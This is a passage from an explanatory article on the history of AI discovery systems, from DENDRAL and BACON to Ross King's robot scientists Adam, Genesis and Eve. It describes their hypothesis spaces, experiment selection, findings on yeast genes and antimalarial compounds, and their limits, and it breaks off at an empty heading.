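# Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge and the Robot Scientists Before It

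## DENDRAL and BACON, discovery programs without laboratories

The Nobel Turing Challenge is the goal of building, by 2050, artificial intelligence systems that carry out research on their own and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and Sony AI proposed it in 2021. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) presents it as the next step in a line of work that began with a chemistry program in the 1960s. How new the goal is therefore depends on what the earlier machines did and how much human help they had.

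The makers of the first discovery programs treated discovery as a kind of search. A chess program needs a way to list the legal moves and a way to pick good ones without following every line of play to its end. A discovery program needs a way to generate hypotheses. It can consider only the hypotheses it can state, and these make up its hypothesis space. Most such spaces are far too large to test every hypothesis, so programmers add heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search toward promising regions but sometimes mislead it. Herbert Simon, who helped build the program BACON, stated this view more generally when he argued that scientists are problem solvers, and Kitano adopts his argument.

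### DENDRAL

DENDRAL began at Stanford University in 1965. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a real scientific task for studying how people get from data to hypotheses, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, offered one. According to *DENDRAL*, a history of the project by Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), Lederberg was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars and wanted to use a mass spectrometer to identify compounds there that no library on Earth listed.

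A mass spectrometer bombards a sample with electrons, breaking its molecules into charged fragments, and sorts the fragments by mass. The resulting mass spectrum lists each fragment's mass and relative abundance, and a chemist has to infer the structure of the original molecule from it.

One chemical formula usually fits many structures. Eight carbon atoms, sixteen hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom can form 790 different molecules without rings if the only limit is valence, the number of bonds that each kind of atom makes. Excluding the chemically unstable ones leaves 698. Lederberg had devised an algorithm that lists every such arrangement exactly once, and this list was DENDRAL's hypothesis space. The algorithm used no chemistry beyond the valences and no data from a spectrum.

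In their 1969 report *Heuristic DENDRAL*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum explain how the program cut the list down in three steps: planning, generating and testing. One of their examples is 3-octanone, a ketone with the formula just given. In a ketone, a carbon atom between two other carbon atoms has a double bond to an oxygen atom.

The planning program works from a table of chemical groups and the peaks typical of each. For a ketone there must be two fragments with masses x₁ and x₂ such that

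x₁ + x₂ = M + 28,

where M is the mass of the whole molecule. The reason lies in where ketones break. The weak bonds are those on either side of the carbonyl group, which is the carbon atom together with its oxygen. A break on the left leaves a fragment made up of the carbonyl group and everything to its right, and a break on the right leaves the carbonyl group and everything to its left. Both fragments contain the group, whose mass is 12 + 16 = 28, so their sum counts it twice. In 3-octanone M is 128 and the two fragments have masses 57 and 99, which add up to 156, or 128 + 28.

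A narrower entry in the table covers ethyl ketones, which have exactly two carbon atoms on one side of the carbonyl group. It requires strong peaks at 57 and 72 and at two masses that depend on M, here 71 and 99. The spectrum has all four, so the program put the ethyl ketone group on GOODLIST, its list of required parts. It put ten other groups, including alcohols and aldehydes, on BADLIST, its list of forbidden parts.

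In the second step the generator treats the required group as a single large atom and attaches the remaining atoms to it in every permitted way. It checks partial structures as it goes and abandons forbidden ones before building on them. For this spectrum it produced three candidates instead of 698. The first was 3-octanone, and the other two differ from it only by a branch in the longer carbon chain.

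In the testing step, the program works backwards from structure to spectrum. For each finished candidate, it estimates how likely each bond is to break and uses these estimates to predict the molecule's spectrum. It discards candidates whose predicted spectrum conflicts with the measured one and ranks the rest by how well they match. Testing comes last because the theory of how molecules break generally needs a complete structure to yield a prediction strong enough to rule anything out.

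Nearly all the chemistry in these steps came from people. No textbook contained a full theory of mass spectrometry, so Bruce Buchanan met almost daily with Alan Duffield, a chemist from Carl Djerassi's laboratory at Stanford, and turned Duffield's knowledge into rules. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) includes a condensed dialogue from such sessions. The chemist lists the three ways ketones break, and at the next meeting remembers two things left out of the first. The programmer gets one of the three wrong and has to rewrite it. Getting this knowledge into the program was among the project's worst bottlenecks. When a test run failed, the chemists also studied the output and worked out what to change.

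The rules proved useful. Buchanan and colleagues gave the same spectra to the program, to graduate students and to a postdoctoral fellow. On one problem, the program found the right structure, two students narrowed the answer to two and four candidates, and the fellow missed it. On another, the program missed the right structure and the fellow narrowed the answer to two candidates, one of them correct. The program took two to five minutes per problem and the chemists took fifteen to forty. There were too few problems to rank the participants, but the results support the conclusion specialists drew at the time, that DENDRAL worked about as well as a young chemist within its narrow domain.

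DENDRAL's successor, Meta-DENDRAL, was meant to address this bottleneck by generating the sort of rules that Duffield had supplied by hand. It took a set of molecules with known structures, together with their spectra, and produced rules that each linked a piece of molecular structure to a way of breaking. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) describes the strategy as reasoning from data to plausible generalizations and then organizing these into a unified theory. Meta-DENDRAL used the same kind of search as DENDRAL in a different hypothesis space. DENDRAL's hypotheses have the form "this sample is 3-octanone", while Meta-DENDRAL's have the form "molecules of this class break at this bond", which is a small piece of theory. Lindsay and colleagues found the step from one to the other surprisingly short. People still supplied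 the known molecules and the vocabulary of atoms and bonds in which the program framed its rules.

DENDRAL contributed less to chemistry than its fame suggests. A version of its generator helped chemists identify compounds from sources including marine organisms and insect secretions, but Lindsay and colleagues concede that few laboratories ever used the whole system. It did best on small problems, where experts needed little help. In an informal check of about a dozen published papers, DENDRAL often found alternative structures that fitted the published evidence, but further data showed that the chemist's own answer was correct in all but one case. Lindsay and colleagues write that the program "finds only what it is looking for", which they consider a strength because the list of candidates would be unmanageable without such biases. However, if the rules wrongly exclude a molecule's structure,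 the program never lists it.

### BACON

BACON was an attempt to do without special knowledge. Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow built a series of programs under this name from the late 1970s on, and the programs started from columns of numbers and a few rules that could apply in any science. The core rules are these:

- If two quantities rise together, try their ratio.
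- If one rises as the other falls, try their product.
- If a term has the same value in every case, report a law.

BACON adds each new ratio or product as a column beside the original quantities and applies its rules to that column too. Its hypothesis space is every expression it can form by multiplying and dividing those quantities.

Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit, is the standard example. Three idealized planets at distances D of 1, 4 and 9 times the Earth's would have periods P of 1, 8 and 27 years.

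| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

The planets' distances (D) and periods (P) rise together, so the program forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. That term rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. It then reports that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period. Even this example involves some search. For instance, D/P also falls as P rises, but their product is just D.

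Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a version that finds laws with more than two quantities by handling data at several levels of description, with direct observations at the bottom and broader hypotheses above. In the ideal gas law, for example, pressure times volume is constant for a given amount of gas at a fixed temperature. That constant can serve as a data point one level up, where comparing different temperatures shows that it is proportional to absolute temperature. A further level brings in the amount of gas. BACON.3 recovered a version of this law, along with Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration. A later version of BACON, with a rule for finding common divisors, recovered some of the early laws of chemistry.

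People already knew all of these laws, and they had also prepared the data. Someone had chosen distance and period as the columns to compare, whereas Kepler started without such a table and had to work out the distances from observations of the planets' positions in the sky. BACON.3 could discover that a variable was irrelevant and ignore it, which partly answers the objection that people chose the variables, but it could do this only for variables that someone had thought to include. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, point out that BACON and similar programs relied on simulated experiments or data that an experimenter typed in. The numbers were also clean. With real measurements, the last column of the table would be only approximately constant, so the program would need a standard for how much variation to accept. Lindsay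 and colleagues contrast BACON with DENDRAL, whose designers assumed that any single datum might be wrong and so did not let any one strict test of agreement decide whether to keep or reject a hypothesis.

Simon's side could defend BACON with an experiment. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Simon and Yulin Qin gave 14 people figures equivalent to Kepler's, without labels or any mention of planets. Four found the law and a fifth came very close. Their working showed search heuristics similar to BACON's. This is decent evidence that the program captures how people look for a formula once they have the numbers. If anything, though, the result supports the objection to BACON. If four people in 14 can get from the table to the law in a laboratory session, much of Kepler's achievement must have been in arriving at the table.

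How much this matters depends on BACON's purpose. *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, a Dutch-language reassessment of the program, distinguishes two aims: explaining how past investigators got from observations to laws, and making new discoveries. The experiment with the 14 people is relevant to the first. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, likewise values BACON for its account of how explicit steps can produce a law, and gives little weight to the rediscoveries. Ross King built the laboratory robots that came next in this history, and what matters for a robot is making new discoveries.

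### From given data to chosen experiments

Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO, from the mid and late 1970s, had no fixed target such as a molecule or a formula. AM started from heuristics about what makes a mathematical idea interesting and built up concepts such as prime numbers. EURISKO extended the approach to other fields, including microchip design. Both needed new heuristics from people to keep going, and Lenat never tried to define the complete space they explored, so nobody could tell what they had left out.

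None of these programs could run experiments to collect new data. Kulkarni and Simon's KEKADA came closer, since it planned experiments as well as forming hypotheses, but they used it to model a discovery that Hans Krebs had already made, the pathway by which the body makes urea. In 1990, Żytkow, of the BACON team, and colleagues described what was, according to King, the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly. A program that controls an instrument can test two hypotheses that fit the existing data equally well by making a measurement for which they predict different results, which a program limited to a fixed table of data cannot do.

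In a closed loop, a program interprets the result of each experiment, revises its hypotheses and chooses the next experiment without human input. Running an instrument is only part of this cycle. Twenty years after Żytkow's system, Sparkes and colleagues observed that most discovery programs still neither designed nor carried out their own experiments. They were writing about an exception, King's robot Adam, the first machine to close the loop and find something new.

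## Adam, the robot that studied yeast genes

Ross King had the idea of automating research in the late 1990s, when he took a post at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth. His team worked on baker's yeast, which grows fast, takes up little room and has cells built much like human ones. They used their machines to investigate what particular genes do. These genes code for enzymes, proteins that each drive a particular chemical reaction in the cell, so finding a gene's function means finding that reaction.

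### The 2004 prototype

King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, tested their first system on a problem with known answers, as BACON's makers had done with the laws of physics. They took a logical model of how yeast makes three amino acids, removed the links between genes and enzymes, and had the system restore them.

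Each yeast strain in the experiments lacked one gene. Without it, the strain cannot carry out one step of the pathway, so it stops growing. Feeding it a chemical made after the missing step should restore growth, while a chemical made before that step should not. A few well-chosen feedings can show which step is missing.

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes tests involving eight genes and nine chemicals. The system could feed the chemicals singly or in pairs, which makes 45 combinations per gene and 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken months, so the team limited the system to five rounds. The chemicals' prices ranged from 10 units for anthranilate to 9,375 for phosphoenolpyruvate.

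Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out how the program chose. As long as more than one hypothesis remained, it worked out what each of them predicted for each available experiment, and then ran the experiment with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = C + p × (cost still to come if the yeast grows) + (1 − p) × (cost still to come if it does not)

Here C is the price of the experiment and p is the probability of growth, given the hypotheses still in play. Because of the last two terms, the cheapest experiment is not always the best choice. Testing anthranilate costs only 10 units, but if every remaining hypothesis predicts growth on it, the test rules none of them out and the full cost of settling the question remains. A chemical at 53 units may be the better choice if only half the hypotheses predict growth on it. Choosing experiments by how much they are likely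 to teach, given the results so far, is called active learning.

King and colleagues found that using the rule cost a third as much as always taking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and that it was competitive with human performance. Much of the hundredfold saving probably comes from differences in chemical prices. One in five of the possible combinations contains phosphoenolpyruvate, which costs over 900 times as much as anthranilate, so choosing at random soon becomes very expensive. The threefold saving is a better measure of what reasoning about the hypotheses added.

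For five of the eight genes, no investigator could have narrowed the answer beyond a group of two to four enzymes, because the chemicals needed to tell the enzymes apart were not available. In Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), King recalls that the team had automated each step separately but not the whole cycle, and that the system had found nothing new.

### From an orphan enzyme to a growth curve

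The team commissioned Adam, a room-sized installation of freezers, incubators, liquid handlers, plate readers and robot arms, at the end of 2005. It could start about a thousand experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. *Supporting Online Material*, the supplement to the team's 2009 report on Adam, describes how they first showed that it could run full cycles by having it repeat the 2004 task, with slightly better results than the original. For new discoveries, they turned to orphan enzymes, which yeast appears to have because the reactions take place, but whose genes nobody has identified.

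One of Adam's hypotheses concerned a gene called YER152C, whose function was unknown. It shows how each step worked.

Adam started from a model of yeast metabolism written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The model included about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that reactions use up and produce. It was a network in which enzymes connected metabolites, and a cell could grow if there was a route from its nutrients to everything it needed. The software listed the reactions that had no gene assigned to them and kept those whose removal would break such a route, since only these should affect growth.

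The enzyme in this case, 2-aminoadipate transaminase, carries out a step in making lysine, another building block of protein. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s, partly because animals lack this pathway, which makes the enzyme a possible target for antifungal drugs. They had known since the 1960s that yeast has at least two forms of it. The public database KEGG already listed a yeast gene for the enzyme, so it was not strictly an orphan, but at least one other gene had not been identified.

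The next step was abduction, or inferring a fact that would explain what one already knows. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who believes that yeast needs sugar, sees yeast thriving in an unknown liquid, and infers that the liquid contains sugar. The conclusion is plausible but may be false, since some yeasts can live on alcohol.

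To abduce which yeast genes might code for the enzyme, Adam's software looked up genes for the same enzyme in other species and found one, in the rat. It then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences and found three, of which YER152C was the closest match. A shared ancestral gene that had kept its function would explain the resemblance, so the software hypothesized, separately for each of the three genes, that it codes for the enzyme. Every hypothesis that Adam could form about gene function linked one yeast gene to one class of enzyme, and these links made up its hypothesis space.

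The software deduced a test from the hypothesis. If YER152C codes for the enzyme, a strain without the gene should respond differently from normal yeast to metabolites close to the affected reaction. Adam looked for metabolites within two reactions of the affected one and had three in stock, including lysine. This method of choosing experiments was simpler than the cost calculation of 2004.

The robot then grew both strains, with and without the added metabolite, on a plate of 96 wells. Each of the four combinations filled 24 wells, in a layout that evened out the effects of position on the plate. When the machine was running at full capacity, plate readers measured the cloudiness of each well, a proxy for the amount of yeast, at least every half hour.

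Finally, the software fitted a growth curve to each well and extracted features such as growth rate and the delay before growth began. It then tested whether decision trees could use these features to distinguish the two strains' responses. For YER152C, the best accuracy was 74%, compared with about 50% for guessing. To check how often chance would produce such a result, the software randomly shuffled the labels many times. The shuffled data did as well or better in 3.32% of cases (P = 0.0332).

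That alone is weak evidence. Among 20 false hypotheses, one would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The team therefore tested the conclusion by hand. They purified the protein that YER152C codes for, mixed it with the enzyme's starting materials and saw the reaction take place. They did the same for the other two candidates and got the same result. They still wrote only that YER152C "probably" codes for the enzyme, but the gene databases of Ensembl and the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) now describe its protein as having this activity.

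### Twelve new findings

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The team counted 12 as new findings, which they arrived at as follows.

| Hypotheses | Number |
|---|---|
| Tested | 20 |
| Passed at P < 0.05 | 18 |
| Passed, but the literature already had good evidence | 5 |
| Passed, but probably wrong | 1 |
| Passed, with no earlier evidence | 12 |

The literature supported six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated these enzymes as orphans because its database, which the team had frozen in October 2006, was incomplete. The team used the six as a positive control, a set of cases with known answers for checking a method. Five passed. Adam's hypothesis for the sixth was right, but its growth data were too weak to confirm it (P = 0.14).

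This is good evidence that the method recognizes a correct hypothesis when it has one. To measure how often it accepts a false one, the team would have needed a set of hypotheses known to be wrong. They had one probable example, Adam's conclusion that the gene YIL033C codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 metabolites Adam tried affected the strain without this gene as predicted, with accuracy of up to 92% and P below 0.0001. But YIL033C was already known to code for part of a switch that regulates many other enzymes, and losing that switch could explain the same results, although the gene may have both functions. Adam could not generate this explanation because its model did not include regulation.

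The statistics for this probable mistake are much stronger than those for the YER152C finding, which turned out to be right. Such statistics measure the strength of the evidence that losing a gene changes the yeast's growth, but they don't explain the change. This is a reason for caution about the 12 new findings, because the team ran direct enzyme tests on only two of them, YER152C and one of the other two candidates for the same enzyme. The evidence for the other ten is growth data and sequence similarity.

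Even so, the findings were hard to obtain. Fourteen of the 20 genes have close relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome, left over from past duplications. When a strain loses one copy, another can do some of its work, so growth changes only slightly. Biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect. Finding the rest took many repeats and careful measurement, and Adam produced 26,495 growth curves from more than 6.6 million readings. According to the supplement, experimental designs of this kind are impractical to carry out by hand.

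### What people supplied

People chose the problem, built the model, stocked the strains and metabolites, and wrote the software for each step. Sparkes and colleagues add that before Adam generated hypotheses, the team corrected the model by hand wherever they noticed conflicts with the database. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a recent survey, lists the model, growth tests, search space and hardware as things the team engineered in advance. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), another recent survey, makes the more general point that the test and the supplied search space limit what such laboratory systems can conclude.

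Gower and colleagues, who include King, think Adam succeeded partly because of its narrowness. The team could have put many more facts about yeast into the model. Leaving them out kept the reasoning manageable and ensured that the robot could test every hypothesis, but it also led to the glutaminase error.

In principle, Adam needed a technician only to bring supplies and remove waste, but the team called its hardware and software "brittle". Adam could run alone for a few days, though the team advised having a technician nearby, and its software components did not yet work together smoothly. According to Sparkes and colleagues, people were also better at spotting physical faults, such as a flawed or misplaced plate, and Adam was not yet cost-effective compared with human scientists.

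Some critics suggested that "laboratory assistant" would be a better name than "robot scientist". Sparkes and colleagues agree that Adam did not work independently, but reply that assistants do not usually form hypotheses, decide how to test them and interpret the results. Kitano later described Adam as automated but not autonomous.

### Lovelace's objection

A deeper criticism is that Adam discovered nothing, because its findings were already implicit in the way people had set up the problem. King's team raised this objection and traced it to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The team accepted that the knowledge Adam produced was modest but denied that it was trivial, since the work on the lysine enzyme helped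 explain, and perhaps solved, a 50-year-old puzzle.

This reply defends the value of the findings more than their originality, but part of the objection has a better answer. The list of candidates was implicit in what people supplied, and anyone who ran the same searches on the same databases would have arrived at YER152C. But the supplied information did not establish whether the candidates were right. That depended on how the yeast grew, and two of the 20 hypotheses failed the test.

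The objection is much stronger for kinds of hypothesis. Adam could not suggest that a gene regulates other enzymes, because nobody had given it a way to represent that hypothesis. When the team reused Adam's growth curves for another purpose, they noticed that most strains with a missing gene grew slightly faster than normal yeast, a finding Adam also had no way to represent. It casts doubt on the common assumption that normal yeast is optimized for growth rate.

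### Normal and revolutionary science

The physicists Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, and Elihu Abrahams responded to the report on Adam in a letter to *Science* in June 2009. They were also responding to another report in the journal, on a program that had derived laws of motion from measurements of moving objects such as a double pendulum. They used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which works within an accepted framework, and revolutions, which replace it. *Communications of the ACM* quotes their conclusion that, even if machines contributed to normal science, there was "no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution" and so establish new physical law.

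King's team replied in August with *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009). They first objected to the letter's claim that normal science adds little to knowledge, a claim that would dismiss most of what scientists do. They agreed that no machine could yet do revolutionary science, but pointed out that a critic's failure to imagine a mechanism does not show that there is none. The mechanism they proposed was gradual improvement, like that of chess programs, which began as weak players and rose to world championship level. The team argued that scientific ability forms a similar continuum, from robot scientists through most human scientists to Darwin and Newton. They added that people and machines together might make scientific revolutions that neither could make alone.

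Byrne and colleagues are right about the burden of proof, but the chess comparison assumes much of what is in dispute. A chess program improves by searching better among moves fixed by the rules, whereas a scientific revolution changes the kinds of hypothesis that scientists can form. A faster Adam with a better database would have found more genes for more enzymes, but it still could not have stated the idea of regulation. The comparison works only if the ability to form new kinds of hypothesis also improves gradually.

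King has since moved somewhat closer to this view, though he still uses the analogy and repeated it to Robohub in 2026. He told Communications of the ACM that Adam knew more facts than any human but lacked the deep understanding needed "to manipulate concepts in novel ways". In his 2026 survey, King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. Adam fits level 3, in which a system runs a closed loop within a question and a range of experiments that people have defined. Level 5 includes creating new concepts and experimental methods, and King writes that reaching the higher levels requires systems that can change how they represent a problem.

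### Genesis

King's current yeast project, Genesis, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, expands both the model and the measurements. Adam could measure only growth, but Genesis is meant to also measure about 100 metabolites inside the cells and the activity of about 6,000 genes. In *Genesis*, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) plan 1,000 miniature bioreactors, which are vessels in which a computer controls the growth conditions. Most biology laboratories have fewer than ten comparable devices. The finished machine would run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. In 2024 it had 12 working bioreactors, and the team still had to expand these to a unit of 48, combine 21 such units, connect the measuring instruments and write much of the software.

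The model, LGEM+, has made more progress than the machine. Like Adam's model, it describes metabolism in logic. When it wrongly predicts that a strain will die, a theorem prover works backwards to find facts that would let the strain live if they were added to the model, and these become hypotheses. Tiukova and colleagues report 2,094 of them. The model's predictions of which genes yeast cannot live without scored 0.266 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gower and colleagues call this the best result for a qualitative model of its type, but well short of the best quantitative models. They suggest improving the model by adding gene regulation. A similar omission led to Adam's glutaminase error.

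Their stated goal is for Genesis to investigate an important area of science a thousand times more efficiently than human scientists. As of the February 2026 version of their chapter, they were still building it, and their next steps included connecting the models to the hardware for closed-loop experiments. In April 2026, King told Robohub that the team was trying to scale up its experiments and that funders generally preferred practical work on human cells to basic research on yeast.

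## Eve, the robot that screened drugs

King's second robot scientist, Eve, worked on the early stages of drug discovery. While Adam had matched genes to enzymes, Eve looked for chemicals that block an enzyme a parasite needs but spare the human version. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes the machine and its first results. The team chose tropical diseases such as malaria and sleeping sickness because these affect hundreds of millions of people and attract little investment from drug companies.

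A search for a new drug usually starts with a library, a collection of thousands or even millions of compounds, and an assay, a test that is cheap and quick enough to run on all of them. A compound that passes is called a hit. Very few compounds in a library work, so even a small error rate in the assay produces many false hits, and each hit has to pass a slower, more careful test. Chemists then look for related compounds that work better. Drug companies had long used robots for the first step, but those robots tested the whole library in order, and no result affected what they tested next.

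### The yeast assay

Eve's main target was dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that cells need to make the building blocks of DNA. The malaria drug pyrimethamine works by blocking it, but many malaria parasites have evolved forms of DHFR that the drug no longer blocks. People have DHFR too, so a replacement drug must block the parasite's version but not the human one.

Yeast also needs DHFR to grow. The team deleted yeast's own gene for the enzyme and inserted a parasite's gene into some strains and the human gene into another, so that each strain's growth depended on the foreign enzyme. They also gave each strain a fluorescent protein of a different color, so that a plate reader could track three strains separately as they grew in the same well with one compound. A useful compound slows the parasite strains but not the human one. If all the strains grow badly, the compound is probably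 toxic to cells in general.

*Yeast-based automated high-throughput screens to identify anti-parasitic lead compounds* (Bilsland, Sparkes and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact criteria for a hit. The software scored each strain by dividing its total growth by its doubling time. A compound counted as a hit if the ratio of the parasite strain's score to the human strain's was more than three standard deviations below its value in untreated wells, and the parasite strain scored less than half as high as the human one. Because the strains shared a well, differences between wells affected them all alike.

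Yeast is useful because nobody can keep *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the main malaria parasites, growing continuously in a laboratory. But yeast is only a substitute, and the assay cannot show whether a compound would reach the parasite inside a patient or harm human cells in ways unrelated to DHFR. As a partial check, the team tested 36 hits from similar screens on live sleeping sickness parasites, and 60% of the hits killed the parasites or severely slowed their growth.

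### Eve's three modes

In library-screening mode, Eve tested each compound once, at a single concentration, and could screen more than 10,000 compounds a day. In hit-confirmation mode, it retested the hits at several concentrations, with eight repeats of each. Advanced commercial systems already worked in much the same way.

The third mode used active learning. Eve's software described each molecule by a long list of yes-or-no entries, each recording whether the molecule contained a particular short chain of atoms. It fitted a linear regression to the results so far, which gave each entry a weight. It then predicted the activity of an untested compound by adding up the weights of the chains in that compound. Chemists call such a formula a quantitative structure–activity relationship. These formulas were Eve's hypotheses, and the possible sets of weights made up its hypothesis space.

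The regression also estimated how uncertain each prediction was. Eve picked the compounds with the highest value of

predicted activity + b × standard deviation of the prediction,

where b sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 1 and that the software predicts an activity of 0.7 for one compound, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.5 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first scores 0.8 and the second 0.9, so Eve tests the second. It looks worse on average but could turn out to be much better, and the result will teach the software more. The 2004 prototype had also used active learning, but to find out which hypothesis was true at the lowest cost. Eve needed good compounds, and improving the regression was only a means to that end.

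Testing one compound at a time would waste most of a plate, so the team designed Eve to choose batches of 64. Finding the best combination of 64 would have taken too much computation, so the software used a greedy method, making the choice that looked best at each step. Ideally, such a machine would design and make new molecules, but Eve had no synthesis equipment and could only choose among the untested compounds in its library.

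### TNP-470 and triclosan

Eve's two best-known findings came from the first two modes. Both involved compounds from a Johns Hopkins University library of about 1,600 drugs, most of which regulators had already approved for other uses. Finding a new use for an existing drug can save years of safety testing. The team considered this library too small for active learning, so Eve tested all of it and then retested the hits.

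The first finding was TNP-470, a compound that other researchers had developed against cancer. To check Eve's result, the team measured how much of it halved the activity of each enzyme. It took 0.16 micromolar (µM) for the DHFR of *P. vivax* and more than 165 µM, about a thousand times as much, for human DHFR.

Earlier studies had shown that TNP-470 binds to another enzyme, MetAP2, in *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, and that it reduces malaria infection in mice. Eve found a second target. Williams and colleagues argue that having two targets could slow the evolution of resistance, since a parasite would have to change both enzymes at once. The thousandfold difference does not make TNP-470 safe, because the compound also binds irreversibly to human MetAP2, which the team gives as the mechanism behind its use against cancer.

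TNP-470 was never approved, although the team refers to it as an approved compound. According to the review *Anticancer and Antifungal Compounds from Aspergillus, Penicillium and Other Filamentous Fungi*, it did not reach the final phase of cancer trials because it stayed in the body only briefly and was toxic to patients' nervous systems. *Discovery and Preclinical Development of Antigiardiasis Fumagillol Derivatives* reports that a related obesity drug, beloranib, failed in its last phase of trials after two patients died, and that US regulators halted trials of a successor over concerns about the heart.

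The second finding, triclosan, is an antibacterial ingredient of some toothpastes. In *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action*, Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018) explained how it acts on the malaria parasite *P. falciparum*. Biologists had known since 2001 that triclosan stops the parasite from growing in the laboratory, and had assumed that it does so by blocking an enzyme called ENR, as it does in bacteria. But the parasite doesn't need ENR while living in the blood, and variants of triclosan that blocked ENR better were no better at stopping the parasite, so the effect had to have another cause.

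Eve's screen suggested that triclosan inhibits DHFR, including the forms that resist pyrimethamine. In a test on purified enzymes, halving the activity took 0.775 µM of triclosan for the *P. vivax* enzyme and 17.2 µM for the human one, a roughly 22-fold difference that is far smaller than the one for TNP-470. The most convincing evidence came from live *P. falciparum* parasites into which the team had inserted the gene for human DHFR. If triclosan works by blocking the parasite's DHFR, the less sensitive human enzyme should protect the parasite, and the altered parasites did tolerate more triclosan.

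The way Eve found triclosan can fairly be described as brute force, although King said in a University of Cambridge press release about the compound that AI makes possible automated scientists that "do not just take a 'brute force' approach".

Neither compound has become a malaria drug. Bilsland and colleagues noted that triclosan's results in mice were contradictory and that chemists might have to modify the molecule so that enough of it reached the parasite and lasted. Some later work went back to the older target, ENR. *Structure-Based Design and Pharmacophore-Based Virtual Screening of Combinatorial Library of Triclosan Analogues* describes variants designed on a computer to block it. The newest use of triclosan is in mosquitoes rather than patients. Jeena, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-mediated triclosan delivery for transmission blocking of Plasmodium in Anopheles stephensi*,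 put mosquitoes in glass bottles coated with triclosan and then let them feed on infected blood. The mosquitoes survived, but up to 86% fewer parasites developed inside them. This was a laboratory experiment with a rodent malaria parasite.

### Whether active learning saved money

The case for active learning rests on a different library, of about 14,400 varied compounds, and on two kinds of evidence.

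The first is a set of real experiments. Eve's software learned from the results for 4,800 compounds, a third of the library, and chose 96 of the other 9,600 for careful testing. The team used early rounds to work out how to combine single quick measurements with repeated careful ones. They then ran three loops of 96 compounds, adding the results to the training data each time. This showed that the cycle worked in practice. The article doesn't give the number of hits from these loops, so the results don't show whether the software chose better than chance.

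A proper comparison needed thousands of cycles, too many to run physically. But Eve had already screened the whole library, so whenever the software chose a compound, it looked up the stored result instead of running the experiment.

To decide when to stop, Williams and colleagues calculated how much active learning gained compared with screening everything. The gain is the saving on compounds that Eve never tests, minus the value of the hits it misses, minus the extra cost of the learning cycles. In slightly simplified notation:

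gain = N × m − H × (V − c) − L × (c − m)

- N is the number of compounds never tested.
- H is the number of hits missed.
- L is the number of compounds tested in the learning cycles.
- m is the cost of one quick test, including time and material.
- c is the cost of one careful test.
- V is the value of a hit.

The middle term contains V − c because missing a hit also avoids the careful test that would have confirmed it. The last term contains c − m because an ordinary screen would also have tested those compounds, but with the quick test.

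Here is an example with invented numbers. A library has 1,000 compounds. A quick test costs 1 unit, a careful test costs 3 and a hit is worth 50. The robot screens 300 compounds quickly, tests 100 more in learning cycles and leaves out 600, among which are four hits. The gain is

600 × 1 − 4 × (50 − 3) − 100 × (3 − 1) = 600 − 188 − 200 = 212.

If each hit were worth 150 units instead, the same four misses would subtract 588 units, and the gain of 212 would become a loss of 188.

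In the simulation for *P. vivax* DHFR, the cheapest choice was to screen between a third and a half of the library (roughly 4,800 to 7,200 compounds). The team also varied the assumed costs and found that active learning was worthwhile under most conditions. They expected larger savings with larger libraries.

This is reasonable evidence that the software learned something useful about which molecules block DHFR, but weaker evidence that companies should change how they screen, because the simulation compared active learning only with testing compounds in random order. The team did not try simpler improvements, such as testing the most varied molecules first, though they expected that this would also beat random order. The result also depends heavily on V. Active learning did best when hits were worth little compared with the compounds used up in careful testing. When a single hit is valuable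 enough, testing everything is the better choice, which is a point in favor of the exhaustive search that Kitano later proposed.

### What people did

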